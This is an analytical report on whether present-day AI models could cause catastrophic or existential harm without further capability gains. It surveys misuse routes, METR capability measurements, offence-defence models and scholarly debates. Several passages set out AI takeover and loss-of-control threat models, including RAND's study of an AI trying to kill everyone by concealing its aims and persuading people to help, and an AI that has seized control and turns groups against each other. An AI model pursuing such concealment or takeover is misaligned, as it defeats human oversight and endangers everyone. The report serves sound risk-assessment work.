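# Catastrophic risk from AI at capability levels already reached

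## What the question asks, and what still changes when capability stops

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems more capable than any that exist today. A narrower question is whether the models that companies have already built could cause a catastrophe, or help people cause one, even if nobody ever trained a better model. The proposed routes include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, misbehaving software agents, military use, failures that hit many systems at once, authoritarian control, and a slow handover of decisions to machines.

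How much a halt to AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on whether present models are already enough to cause one. If they are, the danger would remain after a halt, because those models would keep running on company servers and private computers. Reducing it would then depend on access to the models, defences, and how much authority people give to software. If present models fall well short, a halt alone would prevent most of the danger.

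In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers by source: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs". Only the last, as they describe it, requires agents far more intelligent than people. They wrote that AI systems in 2023 were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. By September 2026, a Straits Times article, *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, could illustrate biological, cyber, military and propaganda risks with models already in use, though none of the incidents it describes was a catastrophe.

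### Terms

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training it on data. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them apply *safeguards* such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and restricting who can use the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

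*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means, such as an internet search. For example, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

A *catastrophe* is harm that kills very many people or does comparable damage to society. Writers set different thresholds, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the threshold is given. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, in which Hendrycks and colleagues include permanent dystopia. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

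*Superhuman misalignment* is the scenario in which systems far more capable than people pursue goals that people did not intend, and nobody can stop them. Present models do not appear to be that capable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI to six models, including the newest flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the institute's standard for employees. An agent of present ability can still do things its operators did not want, which is a separate and smaller worry.

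### What a freeze leaves free to move

*Frozen capability* is the assumption that no new model is more capable than the existing ones, while price, access, tools and use may still change. It is a thought experiment for separating the danger of existing models from that of more capable future ones. It describes late 2026 poorly, because capability is still rising. METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Two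 economists whom Naam cites, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Price is the easiest to see of the things that could still change under a capability freeze. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that Sol outscored the earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost, and that the new Astra's price per token (the unit of text that developers pay for) is 20% below the old one's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, considerably less than its predecessor, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These launches include both better models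 and cheaper ones. A freeze would only forbid the better models, so the best performance already reached could keep getting cheaper indefinitely.

Cheaper access means more users, and the number of users matters even when each is very unlikely to do harm. Suppose N people try to cause a disaster with an AI model's help, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in ten thousand, that chance is about 1% with a hundred attempts and about 63% with ten thousand, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent.

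Spending per task can also grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. More spending does not reliably make up for a model's lack of ability, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise, and a bigger budget would probably not have helped them. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

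The software around a model is a harder case, because it blurs what "capability" refers to. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification steps and other tools rather than from larger models. If he is right, the systems people build from models could keep improving even if the models were frozen. METR got some evidence on the size of this effect when it moved its tests from one software framework to another. On the older set of tasks, GPT-4o handled tasks of 9.2 minutes in the first framework and 6.0 in the second, while OpenAI's o3 handled tasks of 94 minutes in the first and 78 in the second. The gaps nearly vanished on a larger set of tasks. But both frameworks were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how much a framework built for a particular job, such as breaking into networks,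 would add.

Further training, or *fine-tuning*, can also turn an existing model to a new purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in 2022, researchers changed an AI drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. This was a specialised system rather than a chatbot, and generating a candidate is far from building a weapon, but the change was simple. Thieves can steal closed weights or careless staff can leak them, and the copies remain even if the developer later withdraws the model. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, so they could still catch up under a freeze.

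The authority given to AI may be the easiest of these variables to change. A company can let an agent make payments, or an army can let software rank targets, without changing the model. Many firms are holding back for now. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 piece in the newsletter Faster, Please!, doubted that a new record in autonomy would by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. That reluctance is a habit of the people involved, and competition can wear it down even if the models stay the same.

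### Two baselines

The date at which capability is frozen makes a large difference. The 2025-level models are the best of that year, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 2026-level models include Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The best-known measure of the gap between them is METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced.

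METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Where it lacks a reliable human time it uses an estimate. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

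p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so a model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and says nothing about how long a model can work unattended; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

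| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

The two 2025 rows come from the table that METR (2026) published in January, and the Opus 4.6 row comes from Timothy B. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On these figures, Mythos Preview has at least 4.5 times the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of Opus 4.5. These figures are imprecise. GPT-5's value was 138 minutes before METR changed its set of tasks, and METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. When METR added Mythos Preview in May,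 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the model solves too many of the hardest ones for anyone to find its limit.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt that equal multiples mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models, so a model's horizon can grow through that range with little gain in ability. Outside that range, difficulty does rise roughly steadily. The step from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview lies well above 30 minutes, so this objection does not apply to it.

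Critics object more often to the 50% mark, which Marcus calls a low bar. Naam reads Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. The success rate that matters depends on the route to catastrophe. A 50% rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again and see immediately whether an attempt worked. An attacker whose first failure alerts the police needs a rate far above 80%, as does someone who has let an agent run a power station.

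AI agents appear to do worse on real work than on METR's tests, which use self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, by the company's estimate. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. For Google, his figure is nine minutes. The tasks agents can do reliably are therefore much shorter than those they complete about half the time. These are AI research tasks, and they may be a bad guide to what a model could do for a hacker, whose targets give quick and clear feedback.

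Newer measurements are available in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' judgment lags behind these capabilities. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, though the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. The top 2026 models are close together overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,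 but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Results from one model go out of date quickly, even within 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work on the same programming problem with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but if a few months can nearly double the speed of assisted work, a trial that found no uplift from a mid-2025 model cannot settle whether a late-2026 model provides any. Findings of uplift are more likely to hold for later models, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could, unless the developer has tightened the safeguards in between.

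### What each kind of evidence can bear

Theoretical arguments can show that a route to catastrophe is coherent, or that some step in it is a bottleneck, but estimating how likely the route is requires numbers from other sources. People also tend to overestimate the probability of a long chain of plausible steps.

Controlled trials are the best way to find out whether access to a model changes the outcome, because they assign that access at random. Nobody runs one on a real attack, so researchers substitute harmless tasks, usually with few participants, and the models are often outdated by the time the results appear. Simulations can cover situations that trials cannot, such as a nuclear crisis, and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. But they record how a model responds to a script, and the people who would be around it in a real crisis are missing or played by volunteers.

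Incident records, by contrast, describe real targets and real damage. But they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and much of the disclosure comes from the companies whose models were involved. The absence of a catastrophe from the record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If disasters struck at random at an average of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

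Where no data exist, people rely on forecasts, which reflect the forecasters' definitions and blind spots. Naam calculates that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can now complete at 80% success. AI 2027 had warned of a gap between tests and real work, but estimates put that gap at up to about tenfold, which would leave another factor of ten to explain.

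## Theory: whether present capability could cause a permanent catastrophe

The argument that existing models could cause a catastrophe rests on four premises:

1. Some routes to mass harm need only abilities that models already have.
2. Access to those models spreads as prices fall and people copy open weights.
3. Some people misuse the models, or institutions trust them with more than they can handle.
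4. The harm that follows exceeds what society can absorb.

If all four premises are true, a catastrophe could happen without any further progress in AI. It would be permanent only if a fifth premise is also true, that humanity does not recover.

The argument works only if a single route to catastrophe satisfies all the premises. Scam emails plainly satisfy the first three but not the fourth, because society absorbs the losses. An engineered pandemic could satisfy the fourth, but people disagree about whether existing models give a would-be attacker anything important that he lacks. A reader can easily accept each premise with a different example in mind, and so believe a conclusion that no single example supports.

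### Dangerous without being very intelligent

Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early argument for the first premise in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They thought it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Their central concept is *prepotence*. A prepotent technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try.

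"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" lists three abilities that might make a technology prepotent. The first is doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined, which is clearly superhuman. The second is copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can respond. The paper compares such an AI to a virus, which can destroy a far more intelligent host by solving only the narrow problem of getting past its immune system. The third is persuading whole nations to give up control of their resources. The paper notes that one man's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

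Extinction would then be a side effect. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Any particular change to the planet is unlikely to kill everyone, but people depend on many conditions that an unstoppable transformation could remove, and losing any one of them would be enough to cause extinction.

The virus comparison shows that something without general intelligence can destroy something more intelligent, but not that a language model has the narrow ability required. A virus gets what it needs to replicate from its host's cells, whereas a large model can copy itself only onto suitable computers, which people power and repair. Prepotence is also a demanding standard that today's models don't meet, since humanity could switch them off if everyone agreed to. It is more plausible that people could stop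 the damage from existing models but don't, because they disagree, profit from it or notice too late.

Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited, in both capability and scope of application, to pose an existential risk. Under a capability freeze, the scope of application could still grow. They also count a technology as prepotent if it becomes so after deployment, which leaves open the possibility that people make a harmless system unstoppable by building too much on top of it.

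In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI, a system poses an existential danger when it has three properties: it outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. But people can supply the planning and understanding. A government that wants to dominate its rivals already has strategists, and may lack only the means to carry out their plans. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did years of planning and intelligence work for software that had no goals of its own.

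If this is right, a catastrophe doesn't require AI with goals of its own. A small group could use obedient software to take power from everyone else permanently. The argument still requires Carlsmith's first property, which a freeze holds fixed, so someone has to show that existing models perform power-conferring tasks well enough. The conspirators would also have to direct the systems themselves. They can supervise only so many at once, and their communications and purchases leave evidence for investigators.

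### Raising the risk of other disasters

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI could also make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one itself. The paper uses two definitions from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. An *existential risk factor* is a situation that makes such an outcome more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push the combatants towards weapons that might end civilisation, even if the war itself need not.

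They had in mind the AI of 2022 and the years just before: recommendation algorithms, facial recognition, and tools for attacking and defending computer networks. They mapped paths from these technologies to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and stable repression.

One path to permanent catastrophe starts when officials in a powerful state decide that a rival's progress in AI threatens their economic and military lead. A US government commission expressed this fear about China in 2021. Both states then invest more in AI and cooperate less, and they have reasons to neglect safety and build autonomous weapons. Each side may also use AI to break into the other's networks, which adds to the tension. If the rivalry becomes a military confrontation between nuclear powers, a first strike becomes more likely. A nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, widespread famine and possibly human extinction.

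The early steps on this path hardly depend on what AI can do, since governments need only believe that AI will be decisive to start a race. A freeze in capabilities would give them less reason to race, because neither side could hope for a better model, but they could still compete to put existing models into weapons and intelligence work. The later steps are much less certain, and the last one is doubtful.

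How much danger AI adds as a risk factor depends on the size of the original risk and how much AI raises it. Let r be the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe over some period, and suppose AI raises that chance by a fraction k. The added risk is r × k. If r is one in a thousand and AI raises it by half, AI adds one in two thousand. That addition is small even though k is large, and a smaller k could add more if r were larger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen estimate neither number. They also deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so k could be negative for some dangers if AI helps people more than it hurts them.

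They tentatively rank tension between states as more important than surveillance, because tension affects five of the six sources of risk on their map and surveillance affects only one. They call such comparisons speculative, and the number of sources a factor affects is a poor measure of its danger. For example, the path from surveillance to a lasting dictatorship has few steps and doesn't need a war.

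### One decisive event or many small ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens the economy, political institutions and public trust until an event that society could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

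Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The mechanism has four stages. First, something small goes wrong, such as an error in one model. The error then spreads to whatever depends on that model. Next, the effects amplify, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the damage feeds back to its source. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. Societies can become more fragile over time even if they partially recover between shocks.

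The illustration is a "perfect storm" set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights reinforce one another. In places it assumes AI well beyond present capability, though the hypothesis itself doesn't require this. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems handle their own maintenance and even creative work. In a similar comparison, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* describes the effects of the AI of its day, such as distrust and polarisation, as more like the uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter than a thermonuclear exchange.

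Ord takes the contrary view. Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", which excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in total. For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment at which humanity fails.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Kasirzadeh's pathway also ends with a trigger, and Ord could call that trigger the catastrophe and everything before it a risk factor. But the two views lead to different priorities. If a society has become so fragile that any sizeable shock would make it collapse, preventing one shock only delays the collapse until the next. Ord's definition also fits a slow slide into dictatorship poorly, because historians might never agree on when the decisive moment occurred.

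A bigger problem for the accumulative hypothesis is that nobody knows where the threshold is, and Kasirzadeh leaves that for others to work out. Without a rough estimate, an observer can't distinguish a society approaching collapse from one that will recover after a bad decade, and almost any run of bad news seems to confirm the hypothesis.

### The objection that humanity would recover

A catastrophe can be terrible without being permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European civilisation carried on. Anyone who claims that existing AI could end humanity's prospects has to explain why the survivors would not rebuild.

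For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and examined only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it.

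If an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, some people would very probably survive. The AI could not target everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if it aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but it would be hard to reach communities that isolate themselves.

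The third scenario was deliberate warming with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could leave no habitable place on Earth, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. Whoever did this would need to make the gases on a huge scale while hiding the production from international monitoring.

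The team also identified four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios: extinction as its objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to conceal what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to continue after the people who maintained it were gone. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team judged that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make decisions.

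This is strong evidence about existing models, because the study assumed an AI with abilities that no existing model has. People could supply some of the four requirements, including the objective. Today's models cannot meet the last one, because they depend on data centres and power stations that people keep running. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, so extinction through a malfunction of existing systems looks very unlikely.

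Other work on extinction broadly agrees. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the many environments where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail. The review accepts that some possible catastrophes are large enough to overwhelm present defences.

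A small surviving population could grow back to eight billion, but slowly. At 1% a year, 800,000 people would take about 925 years and 5,000 people about 1,435. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pace of farming societies before industry, they would take about 9,200 and 14,300 years, still a short time for a species roughly 300,000 years old. These figures assume that the survivors can find each other and that nothing else goes wrong. Science and decent government would be harder to restore than population size. The survivors would inherit books, tools and scrap metal, but they would have less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors did. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is no precedent for how well one would recover.

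RAND assessed only extinction and excluded collapse and other global catastrophes. Its findings therefore do not settle whether a disaster could be permanent without causing extinction.

### Lock-in, repeated shocks and weakened defences

*Lock-in*, a social or political state that has become very hard to reverse, is the most direct reply to the objection about recovery. After a plague or a war, the survivors are free to rebuild, whereas under lock-in somebody stops them from rebuilding, even though there may be billions of them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that a repressive surveillance state would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if it became stable.

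AI-assisted repression would be hard to make permanent. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died without an accepted heir, when generals or ministers turned against them, when crowds overwhelmed the police, or when foreign armies invaded. Software that searches everyone's messages could help a regime catch plotters and protesters early, if it works as intended, but it does little to settle a disputed succession and nothing to stop a foreign army. Repression in one country therefore does not determine humanity's future permanently. To do that, a regime would have to be worldwide, or so dominant that no outside power could challenge it, and it would have to survive internal conflict for generations.

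A capability freeze could make lock-in easier or harder. A regime's opponents would not get better models, but the regime wouldn't either, and people may learn to evade a surveillance system that never improves.

Loss of control to AI would be another kind of lock-in. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI which had taken control would have no reason to hurry. It could use low technology, as past genocides did, and set one part of the population against another. Permanent control would remove most of the obstacles RAND identified. But this argument applies only once AI has taken control, which present models cannot do against determined opposition, so it concerns misaligned superhuman AI rather than present capability.

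Harm can also become permanent through repetition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A *step risk* comes from a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A *state risk*, such as that of an asteroid strike, lasts as long as the vulnerable situation does, so it builds up over time. The danger from existing models after a freeze would be mostly a state risk. It would accumulate over the years, just as it does over repeated attempts by attackers, so even a small annual risk could become large. If the annual chance of a disaster were 0.1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

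But the annual chance would not stay the same. People patch software and stockpile vaccines, and they would probably restrict the models after the first serious disaster. A shock big enough to bring down the power grid would also shut down the models. Repeated medium-sized shocks are more worrying, because they would leave the technology running and each could hit before society had repaired the damage from the last.

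Finally, a recoverable disaster may leave people less able to cope with the next danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of pandemics. Quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on public trust, so anything that destroys trust makes a later outbreak deadlier. A government absorbed in an arms race also has less attention for other threats. Some writers fear a slower weakening, called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions hand decisions to machines. These arguments depend largely on the later danger. A freeze on AI capabilities would rule out superhuman AI as that danger, so the case for permanent catastrophe must show that another, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change, would destroy a weakened society.

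### Why some researchers expect society to cope

McAleese wrote in August 2022 that systems such as GPT-3 were not a major source of existential risk because their understanding, generality and performance were too low. He thought a dangerous system might need to read scientific papers, run experiments, make complex long-term plans and predict how people would behave. The 2026-level models can read papers and complete some software tasks that take a professional more than a working day, though their judgment is still unreliable. McAleese's conclusion may still hold for these models, but it now needs an argument that doesn't depend on low capability.

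Many people who are very worried about AI still think the danger lies mainly in future systems. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk.

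Other sceptics relied on slow progress. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. Later models have made that claim out of date. Even if it had been true, it would have applied only to future systems, not to the models people already had.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a stronger case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They object to treating AI as a separate species, an autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They intend their own view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on policy.

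*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages in its economic argument, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with the law. Building a new language model is *invention*. Turning it into a better tool for legal research is *innovation*. Persuading law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is *diffusion*, which is slow because organisations must change how they work and deal with regulation. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risk, he says that there is work to do but that society is on track.

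Slow diffusion helps with some routes to catastrophe but not others. A power company that takes fifteen years to put AI in charge of its grid has fifteen years to find the faults. Someone who wants to attack that company needs only a computer and an AI account, and doesn't have to wait for any workplace to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they explain that slow diffusion is their argument about jobs and that resilience is their separate answer to misuse.

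*AI as Normal Technology* defines resilience as spreading defences across society so that no single failure is fatal. It calls the alternative, nonproliferation, brittle because keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint. That criticism is especially apt for open-weight models. The paper's optimism is conditional, since it warns that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may have to fall back on harsher and less effective measures. The companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience should also cover diffuse harms, where institutions must react to effects they could not foresee. This advice is close to Kasirzadeh's concerns, although the outlook is much more optimistic.

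*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, is the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It identifies self-improvement as the biggest disagreement between them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to make any present list of things AI can't do irrelevant. The team may be right, but frozen capability excludes self-improvement by definition, so their central objection does not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case on this question.

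Two other criticisms also apply to existing models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, and that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This makes resilience harder, because engineers can defend a system much better when they know how it fails. But a freeze would also help with this, because engineers could study the same models for years without new ones making their findings obsolete.

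### What a route has to satisfy

With capability frozen, a route to disaster counts as catastrophic only if it meets four conditions:

1. Existing models give someone an ability he would otherwise lack, or hold a position in which their mistakes cause the damage.
2. The harm has a way out of the computer, such as a pathogen, a power grid or a military order.
3. It spreads or repeats faster than people can contain it.
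4. The deaths, or comparable damage to society, reach a stated threshold.

To count as existential, it must meet three more:

5. It reaches virtually everyone, so that no group large enough to rebuild remains outside it.
6. It lasts, because everyone is dead, because the survivors cannot restore what they lost, or because someone prevents them from doing so.
7. Nothing that is likely to happen later, such as a ruler's death or centuries of regrowth, would undo it.

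A route that meets only the first four can still add to existential risk by making another disaster more likely to meet all seven. The added risk is the increase in that probability, which is usually much smaller than the chance that the route itself causes a disaster.

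## Theory: attack and defence when capability stays fixed

Even if nobody ever trained a better model, the yearly risk from existing models could change a great deal. It could keep rising as more people gained access to them, rise for some years and then fall as defences improved, or fall from the start. The outcome depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easily attackers succeed compared with how easily defenders stop them.

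Strategists developed the idea of an offence-defence balance for land invasions, and it is harder to define in computing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) lists several meanings, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much each side has to spend. It concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful. Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises the possibility that cheap AI lets attackers steal more data while critical systems go down less often or for less time. In that case, criminals would be better off, but the risk of catastrophe would probably fall.

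### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. Something similar could happen if capabilities were frozen, since both sides could run more copies of the same model as it became cheaper.

Their cyber model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker spends A units of effort looking for them and the defender spends D, and each unit finds one flaw on average, at random. The number of zero days the attacker can expect to hold is

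E = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the formula gives:

| Effort on each side | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero days the attacker holds | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the flaws the attacker finds stay unfixed. As both search more, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive. A simple model of ground invasion gives the same result, because small armies leave gaps in a front that an attacker can break through, and armies that are large enough fill it.

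They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. A defender who fully covers one point of attack must be able to stop an attack there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, some points must remain open. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere, but do real harm if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't satisfy the requirement that a defender can cover every point, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. If an attacker fires 100 missiles, the defender fires 100 interceptors, and each interceptor hits half the time, 50 missiles get through. With 1,000 of each, 500 get through. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker without limit. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their paper does not settle the most important case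 for this report.

The cyber model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But companies would keep writing software under a freeze, and Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code that defenders have to protect. Defenders reach the right-hand side of the table only if they find flaws faster than people and AI create them.

### Falling cost and the adaptation buffer

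Under a freeze, much of the extra effort by attackers and defenders would come from falling prices. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, which lets everyone, including the developers with the largest budgets, reach higher levels. While both operate, the leading companies stay ahead and can use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by finding flaws before others find them with weaker models.

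When performance reaches a ceiling, as it would under a freeze, smaller developers can catch up with the leaders. Defenders could then no longer count on having the better model, though the largest companies would still have more computers and could run more copies. Pilz and colleagues conclude that near a ceiling the outcome may depend on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

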